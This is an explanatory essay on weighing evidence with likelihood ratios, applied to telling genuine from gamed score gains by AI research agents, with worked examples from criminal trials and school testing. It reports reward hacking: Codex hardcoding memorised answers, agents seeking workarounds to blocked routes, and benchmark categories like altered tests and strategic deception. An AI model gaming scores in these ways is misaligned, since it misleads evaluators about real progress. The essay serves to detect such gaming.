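# Weighing weak signs of genuine improvement against gaming with likelihood ratios

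## How a likelihood ratio weighs a sign of improvement

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Doctors, lawyers and code-breakers use such ratios to combine clues that are weak on their own. The same arithmetic applies to research agents, which are AI systems that propose ideas, run experiments and submit results for scoring with little human direction. When an agent reports a higher score, its work may have improved, or the score may have risen without any improvement in the work.

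The score is usually a proxy for the real goal. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives the everyday examples of user ratings standing in for helpful conversation and passing unit tests standing in for working code. A genuine gain is a rise in the score that reflects progress toward the real goal. Gaming, known in machine learning as reward hacking, means raising the score without matching progress. Research agents have plenty of opportunity to do this. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that an open-ended task with an automatic scorer measures research skill but also invites attacks on the scorer.

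In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write a program for a product of their own that finds which verses of the Quran appear in a noisy transcript. Each agent made three runs, repeatedly editing its program and keeping changes that lowered an error score. Codex finished with a mean error of 0.007, about a tenth of Claude Code's 0.078. But Claude Code's final programs had no verse numbers typed directly into the code, while Codex's had between 19 and 41, many of them memorised answers to single recordings.

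The researchers then repeated the experiment with a held-out test, whose data and scores the agent never sees while it works. They also closed several other loopholes, and the memorising stopped. Codex still did better on the main part of the held-out score, 0.085 against 0.121, but with only three runs for each agent, that margin is weak evidence. The tenfold lead seems to have combined a modest genuine gain with a large gamed one. Sorting results into "genuine" and "gamed" therefore needs a convention, such as counting a gain as genuine if at least half of it remains on fresh data.

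Those researchers had an answer key. For many research goals nobody has one, and an evaluator must fall back on indirect signs. Four are common:

- Agreement across measures: other measures of the same goal rise as well.
- A plausible mechanism: there is a believable account of why the change should help.
- Transfer: the gain persists on data, tasks or models other than those on which the agent obtained it.
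- Resistance to probing: people or programs look for something wrong and find nothing.

A gamed result can show any of these signs, and a genuine one can lack them. A check is any test or observation that serves as such a sign. An evaluator has to decide how much a passed check should change their opinion.

### The odds form of Bayes' theorem

Write E for the outcome of a check. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each explanation once E is in:

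P(genuine | E) = P(E | genuine) × P(genuine) / P(E)

P(gamed | E) = P(E | gamed) × P(gamed) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), the overall probability of the outcome:

P(genuine | E) / P(gamed | E) = [P(genuine) / P(gamed)] × [P(E | genuine) / P(E | gamed)]

The left side is the posterior odds, which are the odds of genuine gain against gaming after the evidence. The first bracket is the prior odds, which are the odds before the evidence, and the second bracket is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours genuine gain, and one below 1 favours gaming. Odds of *o* to 1 correspond to a probability of *o* / (1 + *o*). *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) works through the same algebra for an AI system that forecasts yes-or-no events. The system takes its prior odds from a quantitative model and multiplies them by one likelihood ratio for each relevant factor.

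Alan Turing reached the formula by counting cases in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper on code-breaking (typeset in 2015). He supposed, with facts he called "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate", that one man in five dies of heart failure, that two thirds of those men die in bed, and that a quarter of other men do. Of 60 men, 12 would then die of heart failure, eight of them in bed, and 48 would die of something else, 12 of them in bed. If a man died in bed, the odds that he died of heart failure are therefore 8 to 12, or 2/3. The formula gives the same odds, since prior odds of 1/4 times a likelihood ratio of 8/3 (2/3 divided by 1/4) equal 2/3.

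Turing called the ratio the "factor" in favour of a theory, but Bayesian Spectacles' *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?* traces likelihood ratios back to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777.

### Why an impressive sign can carry no weight

If a sign is equally probable under genuine improvement and under gaming, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however striking the sign looks. The statistician I. J. Good made the same point in legal terms in *Weight of Evidence*, writing that the weight of a piece of evidence depends only on its probability given guilt and its probability given innocence.

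*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) applies this to research that relies on generative AI. Its main example is software that reconstructs what a person saw from a recording of brain activity. As an illustration, suppose faithful reconstructions look realistic 95% of the time and unfaithful ones 90% of the time, because the image generator produces realistic pictures whatever the brain signal contains. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or 1.06, so a realistic look raises a 50% chance that the reconstruction is faithful to only about 51%. Another test of the same reconstruction is whether someone can use it to pick the true image out of 100 candidates. If faithful reconstructions pass this test 90% of the time and unfaithful ones 1% of the time, again as illustrative figures, the ratio for a pass is 90.

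Genuine results pass most sensible checks, so the top of the fraction is usually close to 1, and a sign's weight depends mostly on the bottom, which is how likely the sign is under gaming. The second sign, a plausible mechanism, is therefore weak evidence when the result comes from a research agent. A language model can write a fluent rationale for nearly any change to a program, including one that works by gaming, so the ratio is close to 1. The rationale might carry more weight if it led to a specific prediction that could have failed.

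A less obvious problem is that measures can agree because they rely on the same features. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe reconstructions that scored about 75% in a two-way identification test, where guessing gives 50%. The test compared images by the same computed features that the software had used to build them, which explains why the two agreed. On an independent measure, the correlation between pixels, the same reconstructions scored close to chance.

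The denominator of the likelihood ratio is how often gamed results pass the check, and measuring it requires running the check on results already known to be gamed. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a paper on a self-improving research agent, describes such a calibration, which uses known good results, deliberately injected bad ones and an independent reviewer. Without something similar, an evaluator's figure for the denominator is a guess.

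### Decibans

Multiplying many ratios is awkward, and people judge large ratios badly, so Turing and Good worked with logarithms. The weight of evidence in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibans, a ratio of 2 is about 3, and a ratio of 1 is 0. Evidence for gaming has a negative weight. Adding the weight of evidence to the prior odds in decibans gives the posterior odds in decibans.

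Good (1979) recalls in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* that the deciban gets its name from Banbury, the town where the code-breakers' score sheets were printed. He thought a deciban, or half of one, was about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that human intuition can perceive. One deciban moves even odds to roughly 5 to 4.

Turing's paper adds up the evidence from three signs that a man died of heart failure. Dying in bed scores 4.3 decibans. Having a father who died of heart failure scores 3.8, because Turing supposed this true of two fifths of heart-failure deaths and one sixth of others. Having a bedroom on the ground floor scores 10, because the fractions are one half of heart-failure deaths and one twentieth of others. The total is 18.1 decibans. Prior odds of 1 to 4 subtract 6, leaving 12.1, which is odds of 16 to 1 for heart failure.

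### Four passed checks

Suppose a research agent reports a higher score, and the evaluator runs one check for each of the four signs. For every check, 90% of genuine results pass and 30% of gamed results pass, so each pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3, or 4.8 decibans. The agent's result passes all four checks, which gives a combined likelihood ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, or about 19 decibans. If genuine gain and gaming were equally likely before the checks, the posterior odds are 81 to 1 and the probability of genuine gain is 81/82, or 98.8%.

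| Checks passed, none failed | Combined ratio | Decibans | Probability of genuine gain, even prior odds | Probability of genuine gain, prior odds 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 3 | 4.8 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 9 | 9.5 | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 14.3 | 96.4% | 75% |
| 4 | 81 | 19.1 | 98.8% | 90% |

A failed check counts for more than a passed one here. Genuine results fail 10% of the time and gamed ones 70%, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of 1/7, or −8.5 decibans. Three passes and one failure give a combined ratio of 27/7, about 3.9, which raises a 50% prior probability of genuine improvement to only 79%. An evaluator who leaves out the failure would overstate that probability as 96%.

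Turing also found that the average ratio in favour of a false explanation is exactly 1, which provides a way to check the sums. Suppose a result is gamed, so that genuine improvement is the false explanation. The result passes 30% of the time, giving a ratio of 3 in favour of genuine improvement, and fails 70% of the time, giving a ratio of 1/7. The average is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. If a set of assumed pass rates gives a different average, there is a mistake in the rates or the arithmetic.

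The 98.8% figure is reliable only if the evaluator knows the prior odds, the checks are conditionally independent, and nobody chose which checks to show.

The **prior odds** come from the base rate of gaming, the share of comparable results that are gamed, which depends on the agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tests successive versions of an agent that rewrites its own software, using the task of writing fast code for graphics processors. The first version gamed 55% of the time, a later one 39% and a still later one 32%. Taken as base rates, these give prior odds of 0.8, 1.6 and 2.1. After one passed check, the probability of genuine gain would be 71%, 82% or 86%. After four, it would be between 98% and 99.5% for all three, so a long run of independent passes nearly outweighs differences of this size, but it does not outweigh a base rate of 90%, as the last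 column of the table shows.

Which results count as comparable is a matter of judgement. Good noticed the same difficulty with criminal suspects, whose initial probability of guilt is far smaller if they are treated as random people in the world than if they are treated as residents of the village where the crime took place. For an agent, the share of all its runs that involve gaming may understate the initial probability of gaming, because gaming raises scores and evaluators see the high-scoring results. Evaluators also can't safely reuse a rate from last year's models. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models game more often, with some benchmarks supporting each answer.

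We can multiply the ratios only if the checks are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the gain is genuine or gamed, the outcome of one check doesn't change the probability of another's outcome. Turing illustrated this with the dead man: if we already knew that he died of heart failure, learning that he slept on the ground floor should not make it more likely that he died in bed. Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* lists the rule as a theorem, which requires independence under both explanations.

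The checks can be related across all results and still meet the condition. In the running example, with even prior odds, 60% of all results pass any given check, but 75% of those that pass one check pass the next. This relation is harmless because it arises from each check responding to whether the gain is genuine. It becomes a problem if the checks are still related among the gamed results alone.

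The same problem arises in medical testing. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* deals with diseases for which no perfect test exists. Two tests for such a disease may measure the same substance in the blood, or both may work better in severe cases, and analysts who ignore the connection get biased estimates of the tests' accuracy. For a research agent, the likely connection is a single flaw that lets a gamed result pass several checks at once. If the test data leaked into training, for example, every measure computed from those data may rise together, and the true combined ratio can be far below 81.

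A sign of improvement can be counted at full value when nobody has selected which signs to report. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie but can leave things out, and he points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. A buyer who inspected the box unaided could count the stamp at full value. A buyer who hears about it from the arguer learns that he found at least one favourable sign to mention, which is weaker evidence. The same problem arises when an agent runs twenty checks and reports four, or keeps resubmitting its work until it passes.

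### Gaming covers many strategies

The running example gives "gamed" a single pass rate, though the word covers many methods. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting gaming, sorts its cases into types that include padded or flattering style, tables of hardcoded answers, altered tests, interference with the computer's files and strategic deception. A held-out test should catch hardcoded answers quite reliably, but it will do little against an agent that has learned what style a grader likes, because that style works on new questions too.

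The probability of passing a check under gaming is therefore an average over strategies, with each strategy weighted by its share of gamed results. Suppose two thirds of gamed results come from crude methods that pass a check 10% of the time, and one third from subtle methods that pass 70% of the time. The average is 30%, as in the running example, and the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3. The probabilities have to be averaged before the division, because averaging the ratios gives the wrong answer. The ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 against crude gaming and 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.3 against subtle gaming, and their weighted mean is 6.4, more than double the correct value.

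A mixture of this kind also undermines conditional independence, even if the checks have no ingredient in common. Subtle methods account for a third of all gamed results but 78% of those that pass the first check. Gamed results that pass the first check therefore pass the second 57% of the time, rather than the 30% expected under independence, and the second pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 instead of 3. Good noted that independence under both explanations usually requires each to be a "simple" hypothesis, one that fixes the probability of every outcome. "The gain is gamed" is not simple in that sense. The remedy is to calculate the probability of the whole set of outcomes for each strategy separately, then average across strategies.

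The shares themselves change over time. After Askarbekuly and colleagues redesigned their experiment, hardcoded answers disappeared from Codex's programs, but Codex still over-tuned to the data it could see. Rogero describes agents that looked for workarounds when developers blocked one route to leaked answers. Closing a loophole tends to remove the crude strategies first, so a pass rate measured on earlier gamed results may well be too low for later ones.

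### Chance as a third explanation

A score can also rise by luck. Training a model involves random choices, which programmers fix with a number called a seed, so the same code often scores differently with different seeds. *Infinity Machine* reports a gain of 0.017 at twice the cost, measured on one seed, and notes that this is within the noise. The gain did not come from gaming, but it may not reflect a real improvement either.

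Turing warned about this sort of omission. After calculating odds of about 60 to 1 for a rule in a cipher, he called the argument "to some extent fallacious", because it allowed for only two possibilities when there were many.

Some of the four checks don't help distinguish luck from genuine improvement. A probe should find nothing wrong with a lucky result, so lucky results should pass the probing check about as often as genuine ones. Suppose the starting probabilities are 40% genuine, 40% gamed and 20% lucky, and that lucky and genuine results both pass the check 90% of the time. After a pass, the probability of gaming falls to 18% and the probability of genuine improvement rises to 55%, but the probability of luck also rises, to 27%.

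Repeating the run is the direct remedy, and several research agents now do it automatically. The system in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) measures how much the score varies between seeds before crediting any improvement, and reruns the agent's reported best on new seeds. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes teams of agents that all build on one current best program. They follow a fixed rule of accepting a gain larger than two standard deviations of the noise, rerunning a smaller gain with a second seed, and rejecting anything that is not a gain. Such teams have particular reason to be careful, since a lucky program promoted by mistake becomes the baseline for every later comparison. Reruns don't help against gaming, because a program with memorised answers will usually score just as well the second time.

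## Three criminal trials that put numbers on circumstantial evidence

Much like someone evaluating a research agent, a jury must judge events it did not see from clues that are each open to doubt. Lawyers and expert witnesses have occasionally tried to help by putting probabilities on those clues. In an English rape case of the 1990s, the defence asked jurors to multiply likelihood ratios, and the appeal judges rejected the method even though the arithmetic was sound. In a Californian robbery trial in 1964 and the English murder trial of Sally Clark in 1999, the prosecution's arithmetic was wrong, and both juries convicted.

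### A DNA match against a failed identification

In *R v Adams*, prosecutors charged Denis Adams with raping a stranger. His DNA matched semen from the victim and he lived in the area, but the rest of the evidence favoured him. The Open University's *Expert evidence and forensic science in the courtroom* reports that the victim described a man aged 20 to 25. Adams was 37. The victim did not pick him out of a line-up, and she put his age at 40 to 42. His girlfriend gave him an alibi, and *Fundamentals of statistical evidence* (Aitken and Taroni, 2008) notes that the prosecution did not challenge it.

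The prosecution put the match probability at 1 in 200 million. This is the chance that an innocent, unrelated man would have the same DNA profile. The defence argued for 1 in 20 million, or even 1 in 2 million, and called a statistician, Peter Donnelly, to explain how jurors could weigh the match against the other evidence. Nautilus' *The Odds of Innocence*, by Leila Schneps and Coralie Colmez, reproduces the calculation, with a pseudonym for Adams. The ratios here compare guilt with innocence, so a ratio below 1 favours Adams.

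1. Prior odds: about 150,000 men lived in the area, and Donnelly allowed a 75% chance that the attacker was one of them. Sharing that 75% equally gives each man a chance of 1 in 200,000.
2. Failed identification: Donnelly supposed that the victim would fail to identify Adams 10% of the time if he was guilty and 90% of the time if he was innocent, a ratio of 1/9.
3. Alibi: he supposed that a guilty man would produce this alibi 25% of the time and an innocent man 50% of the time, a ratio of 1/2.
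4. DNA match: a match is certain if Adams was guilty and has a probability of 1 in 200 million if he was innocent, a ratio of 200 million.

The first three figures multiply to 1 in 3.6 million. Multiplying by 200 million gives odds of about 56 to 1 for guilt, a probability of 98%. Adams's plea of not guilty makes no difference, because guilty and innocent defendants both enter one, so its ratio is close to 1.

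The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the table starts with the DNA match and then adds the two items that favoured Adams.

| Evidence counted | Match probability 1 in 200 million | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds and DNA match | 1,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Failed identification added | 111 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Alibi added | 56 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 | 0.56 to 1 |
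| Final probability of guilt | 98% | 85% | 36% |

Neither item is strong, but together they cut the odds of guilt by a factor of 18, or about 12.6 decibans. The disputed match probability made a larger difference, 20 decibans. Adams was very probably guilty on the prosecution's figure but probably innocent on the lowest defence figure. Balding (1997) reports in *Probable cause?* that the defence put the final odds as low as 3 to 1 for guilt, so it must have used somewhat different inputs.

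All three columns assume that, if Adams was innocent, the attacker was unrelated to him. Adams had a half-brother in his twenties whose DNA nobody tested, and a close relative's DNA is far more likely to match than a stranger's. "Innocent" therefore covers at least two explanations with very different match probabilities, as "gamed" covers many strategies.

The calculation also guards against the prosecutor's fallacy, the common mistake of treating the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent as the probability that the defendant is innocent. Aitken and Taroni illustrate it with a town where one man out of 20,000 has committed a crime. The culprit was a miner, and trace evidence at the scene matches all 200 of the town's miners. The trace matches 1% of innocent men (199 of 19,999), but 99.5% of the men it matches are innocent (199 of 200). Balding describes an English case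 from shortly before Adams's trial, that of Andrew Deen, whose conviction the Court of Appeal overturned in 1993. Prosecution witnesses had presented a 1 in 3 million chance that an innocent man would match as a 1 in 3 million chance that Deen was innocent.

### The judges' objections and the statisticians' replies

The jury convicted Adams in January 1995. The Court of Appeal overturned the verdict in April 1996, finding that the trial judge had summed up Donnelly's evidence incorrectly. It added that the jury should never have heard that evidence, although neither side had argued the point. At the retrial, the defence gave jurors calculators and a form for entering their own probabilities. The second jury also convicted Adams. In October 1997 the Court of Appeal dismissed his second appeal and ruled against the method.

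Most of the judges' reasons concerned the numbers and the jurors who would have to use them. In the 1996 judgment, *Regina v Adams*, Lord Justice Rose called it artificial to put a percentage on one item of evidence in isolation. Jurors who agreed on the strength of an item might still choose different figures, and an average would reflect nobody's view. He also held that weighing evidence is the jury's job, and that jurors should do it using common sense and knowledge of the world. In the 1997 judgment, the judges called the method "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment". Schneps and Colmez recount that when Donnelly told the court that its calculators should now show 31.6, the judge protested that his showed zero, which gives this worry some basis.

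The objection to subjective numbers is serious, because Donnelly's 10% and 90% were only illustrations. Suppose one juror thinks there was a 50% chance that the victim would fail to identify Adams if he were guilty, because people often get a poor look at an attacker, while another puts the chance at 2%. If both accept the other figures and a match probability of 1 in 20 million, the first juror gets odds of 28 to 1 for guilt and the second gets 1.1 to 1.

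But those two jurors would disagree without the numbers too, and their disagreement would be harder to see. Anyone who reaches a verdict has to decide how much a failed identification counts against a DNA match. Balding observes that few critics of the method can offer a good alternative. The jurors also don't have to average their figures. Each could fill in the form, see which figures mattered most, and vote according to their own result.

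Schneps and Colmez trace a different worry, that numbers persuade too well, to Laurence Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), which argued that numbers may intimidate juries because they seem inexorable. In Adams's case, however, the prosecution's evidence already included a number. Jurors who heard "1 in 200 million" from the prosecution and unquantified doubts from the defense were probably at more risk of intimidation than jurors who heard numbers from both.

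These objections don't show a mistake in the arithmetic, and the judges expressly left aside the merits of Bayes' theorem as mathematics. If a juror accepts the prior odds, the ratios and the conditional independence of the items, the posterior odds follow. Independence is fairly easy to defend here, since a girlfriend's willingness to provide an alibi has little to do with a victim's memory for faces. It would have been wrong to multiply separate ratios for the victim's description of a younger man, her failure at the line-up and her estimate of Adams's age as if they were independent, because all three depend on the same memory. Donnelly avoided this problem by using a single ratio for them.

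### Dependent traits in *People v. Collins*

In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. She saw a young woman with blond hair running away. A neighbour saw a woman with a blond ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police later arrested a married couple, Janet and Malcolm Collins, who roughly fitted these descriptions.

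The eyewitness identifications were shaky, so the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain that the probabilities of independent events can be multiplied. The prosecutor then supplied the probabilities himself. A reference article on *People v. Collins* lists them:

- Yellow car: 1 in 10
- Man with a moustache: 1 in 4
- Woman with a ponytail: 1 in 10
- Woman with blond hair: 1 in 3
- Black man with a beard: 1 in 10
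- Interracial couple in a car: 1 in 1,000

The product is 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor called his figures conservative and said the real chance was more like 1 in a billion.

In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California reversed Malcolm's conviction. It objected first that the prosecutor had no evidence for any of the six figures. The court doubted that anyone could collect such evidence, because nobody could determine which people and cars might have been at the scene.

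Its second objection was to multiplying the six figures together, which is valid only if the traits are independent. Most men with beards also have moustaches, so those two traits are not. If every bearded man had a moustache, the moustache's factor of 1 in 4 would add nothing and the product would be 1 in 3 million. The last factor, for an interracial couple, also overlaps with the others, which already describe a Black man and a white woman. Better estimates of the six figures would not have fixed these overlaps.

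The prosecutor also gave a probability under only one hypothesis. He estimated how often a random couple would fit the description, and assumed that the guilty couple fitted it. The court pointed out that the witnesses might have been mistaken, or that the driver might have worn a false beard. A match was therefore not certain even if the Collinses were guilty. Witnesses disagreed about whether Malcolm had a beard that day, and Brooks remembered the woman's hair as lighter than Janet's looked at trial.

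Finally, the prosecutor invited the jury to infer that there was one chance in 12 million that the couple were innocent, which is the prosecutor's fallacy. To show how far off this was, the court accepted his figure and asked how likely a second couple was to fit the description. If 12 million couples might have been at the scene, the chance that exactly one fits is about 37%, and the chance that more than one does is about 26%. The witnesses saw one such couple, so at least one exists, and the chance that there is another is 26/(37 + 26), or a little over 40%.

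The odds form gives the probability that the Collinses were innocent, which the previous calculation still does not. If each of the 12 million couples is equally likely to be guilty at the start, the prior odds against the Collinses' guilt are about 12 million to 1. A likelihood ratio of 12 million brings the odds to even. If only 2 million couples could have been there, the odds of guilt would be 6 to 1. Both answers leave out the rest of the evidence, such as Malcolm's attempt to hide from the police, and use the 1 in 12 million figure, which the court had good reason to reject.

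### Two infant deaths in the Clark family

Sally Clark, an English solicitor, lost her son Christopher in December 1996, when he was 11 weeks old, and her son Harry in January 1998, when he was 8 weeks old. In November 1999 a jury convicted her of murdering both. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had testified that the chance of two deaths from sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death) in a family like hers was about 1 in 73 million.

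The statistician Philip Dawid, who examined this figure for Clark's appeal, explains in *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid* that it came from a study of about 470,000 births. The study estimated a SIDS rate of 1 in 8,543 for families with none of three risk factors: a smoker in the household, no waged income, and a mother under 27 with a child who was not her first. Squaring 8,543 gives about 73 million.

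Squaring is valid only if a first cot death in such a family does not change the risk to the next baby. Dawid thought this an extreme assumption, since siblings share genes and a home. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of these families have a hidden predisposition that accounts for half of their cot deaths. Two deaths would then occur in about 1 family in 2.9 million, 25 times as often as Meadow's figure implies. The health service does not seem to have assumed independence either. After Christopher's death, Clark had joined a programme for parents who had lost a baby to cot death. In *R v Clark* (2003), the Court of Appeal remarked that the programme would be wasted effort if the 1 in 73 million figure were right.

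The starting rate was uncertain too. Dawid roughly reconstructed the data and found that the true rate for such families could easily be three times higher, which would turn 1 in 73 million into about 1 in 9 million. The researchers had also used the same data to choose the three risk factors and to estimate the rates. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) warned that this double use can introduce biases.

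Dawid considered a second error far more important. Two cot deaths in one family are very rare, but so are two murders, and nobody at the trial compared the two probabilities. He applied Meadow's method to murder. Of 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were later recorded as murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate gives about 1 in 2.2 billion for two murders in one family. By the trial's logic, this would practically rule out murder. Dawid did not think this figure reliable either, but it shows that a small probability proves little by itself.

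He then showed the correct calculation with made-up numbers. Suppose two cot deaths occur in 1 family in 5 million and two murders in 1 in 15 million. Among 150 million families like the Clarks, 30 would lose two babies to cot death and 10 to murder. The Clarks are one of those 40 families, so before any medical evidence the probability of murder is one quarter. Suppose also that the medical findings would appear in 1 in 20 double murders and 1 in 100 double cot deaths. The likelihood ratio is then 5 in favour of murder, which raises the odds of murder from 1:3 to 5:3, a probability of 62.5%.

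The prior odds could well have been less favourable to the prosecution. CAUSEweb's *I was quoting the statistics, I wasn't pretending to be a statistician* cites an estimate by a Professor Hill that, in a family with two infant deaths, SIDS is about 10 times more likely than murder. With those prior odds, the medical evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 990 to make murder 99% probable.

Most of the evidence for murder fell well short of that. The prosecution listed seven similarities between the deaths, including the babies' ages and Clark being alone with each when he was found unconscious. The Court of Appeal thought that only two, the signs of earlier abuse and of recent injury, could really point to guilt. Experts disputed much of the evidence for those two. The other similarities would also be common among innocent deaths, because babies are most vulnerable in their first weeks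 and spend much of that time alone with their mothers.

The medical evidence was also incomplete. The pathologist had received unusual results from bacterial tests on Harry, discounted them, and told neither the prosecution nor the defence. Experts who later saw the results thought Harry might have died of an infection. The court quashed the convictions in January 2003 mainly because the results had not been disclosed, though it said the statistics would probably have been enough reason by themselves. The judges accepted that the pathologist honestly believed the boys had died unnaturally. An investigator can distort the evidence without meaning to deceive, by leaving out results that seem unimportant.

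### Setting out a calculation that others can check

To avoid these errors, an evaluator should state both hypotheses, give the probability of the evidence under each, and justify every multiplication. *Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) describes an expert who did most of this in *R v T*, a murder case that reached the Court of Appeal in 2010. The hypotheses were that T's trainers had left the shoeprints at the scene, or that other shoes had. A matching sole pattern was certain under the first hypothesis and had a probability of 20% under the second, because a fifth of the shoes in a forensic database had that pattern. The likelihood ratio for the pattern was therefore 5. The expert calculated ratios for size, wear and damage in a similar way, apparently allowing for the connection between size and wear, and reached a combined ratio of about 100.

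However, the expert's report contained the phrase "moderate degree of scientific support" but not the calculation behind it. The court objected to this omission and to the data. The manufacturer had distributed about 786,000 pairs with that sole in a decade, while British shops had sold some 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years. By those figures, roughly 1 pair in 380 had the pattern, so the ratio for the pattern alone would be about 380 instead of 5. The court ruled that experts should not use likelihood ratios for footwear, and suggested that they might say only that a shoe "could have made" the mark.

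Redmayne and colleagues reply that "could have made" is consistent with any other shoe having made the mark, and that separate ratios let a second expert check the first expert's work. The gap between 5 and 380 supports both sides. It shows how much the result depends on the choice of comparison group, but a critic can find the gap only if the expert discloses the figures.

The same mistakes are easy to make with a research agent. In the earlier example of four independent checks, a gamed result passes all four only 0.8% of the time. Concluding that a result which passes all four has a 0.8% chance of being gamed would be the prosecutor's fallacy, because that chance also depends on the base rate of gaming. The 0.8% figure also requires evidence that the checks are independent, just as squaring 1 in 8,543 required evidence that the two deaths were independent.

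## School test scores in Kentucky and Chicago

A court judges one case at a time, and the prior odds in those trials were hard to defend. School systems produce thousands of comparable results every year, so researchers can try to estimate how often gains are gamed. Test scores are a proxy for learning, which can't be observed directly, and teachers whose schools face rewards or penalties have a reason to raise scores any way that works. In Kentucky, researchers studied how much of a statewide rise in scores was genuine. In Chicago, researchers estimated how many classrooms had cheated, then retested some of them to check the method.

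### Kentucky's gains on other tests

In the early 1990s Kentucky began to reward or penalise schools largely according to changes in their scores on a new state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). In part of the test, students performed tasks instead of choosing from printed answers. Policymakers hoped this format would prevent the score inflation that had often occurred when officials judged schools by multiple-choice tests.

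KIRIS scores rose sharply. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared the rise with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of students across the country, and the ACT, a college entrance test.

| KIRIS gain | Outside test | Gain on the outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade reading, 1992–94 | NAEP | None to match |
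| Fourth- and eighth-grade mathematics, 1992–94 | NAEP | About a quarter as large |
| High-school reading and mathematics | ACT | None to match |
| High-school science | ACT | About a fifth as large |

The mathematics gain in the lower grades transferred in part, which suggests that it was partly genuine. How large the genuine part was depends on how much of a real gain should carry over from one test to the other. Suppose KIRIS scores rose by 20 points and NAEP scores, on the same scale, by 5. If real learning shows up equally on both tests, 5 of the 20 points were genuine. If only half of it carries over, 10 were. In general:

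genuine share = (outside gain / reported gain) / share of a real gain that carries over

Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, point out that even meaningful gains usually carry over only partly from one test to another, because any two tests are designed to support somewhat different conclusions. They think a simple comparison is useful only when the gap is very large, as it was in Kentucky. If the whole mathematics gain on KIRIS were genuine, only a quarter of the real learning would have carried over to NAEP, which is hard to believe when the state had designed KIRIS partly around NAEP's frameworks. In fourth-grade reading, no plausible rate of carry-over would make the gain genuine, since a large improvement in reading should have raised NAEP scores at least a little.

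Students had little reason to try hard on NAEP, but this could explain part of the gap only if their motivation changed over time, for instance because teachers urged them to try harder on KIRIS each year. If they made equally little effort on NAEP in 1992 and 1994, both scores would be low and the gain between them would be about right. Motivation also explains the ACT results poorly, because college applicants have a strong reason to do well. The ACT average can fall, however, if more students of middling ability take the test. Because the two outside tests have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two tests with the same weakness.

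Koretz and Barron also found a sign of gaming within KIRIS. Schools with large gains tended to have a bigger gap than other schools between students' performance on reused and new questions, which suggests that teachers had coached students on old papers. The researchers considered this evidence more ambiguous than the comparison with outside tests, but neither different content nor low motivation easily explains the gap, because the new and reused questions were on the same test.

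*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports that teachers gave test preparation and familiarity much more credit than improved knowledge for their schools' initial gains. Teachers who wanted praise for their work had an incentive to credit improved knowledge, so their answers are fairly strong evidence that preparation and familiarity mattered more, though some may have disliked the test enough to belittle it.

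Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, explains how one gain can be partly genuine and partly inflated. A test covers a small sample of a large subject. If someone teaches job applicants the 40 words on an employer's vocabulary test just before they take it, they really do know those words, but their scores no longer reflect the size of their vocabularies. Teachers do something similar when they move lesson time towards topics that the test favours. Students learn more about those topics and less about others, and the score becomes inflated if the neglected topics matter too. Coaching in test-taking tricks, by contrast, can make scores exaggerate what students know even about the tested material. A student who has learned to eliminate wrong answers in a multiple-choice test may be able to solve fewer equations than the score implies.

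Kentucky's NAEP gains in mathematics were also typical of other states, which did not have KIRIS. So even the genuine part of the gain may have had little to do with Kentucky's reforms.

### Two weak signs of cheating in Chicago

Some teachers go further than coaching. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and administrators in Chicago who had altered students' answer sheets or given them the answers. They had students' answers to every question on the city's reading and mathematics tests from 1993 to 2000, covering more than 40,000 classroom-years. They had no direct observations of cheating, so they relied on two signs that can each have an innocent explanation.

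One sign is a jump in scores that vanishes the next year. If a teacher corrects the answer sheets, the students have learned nothing extra, and their next scores should show a small gain or a fall. If a talented teacher produced the jump, much of it should last. Jacob and Levitt ranked each classroom's average gain against other classrooms on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated:

fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

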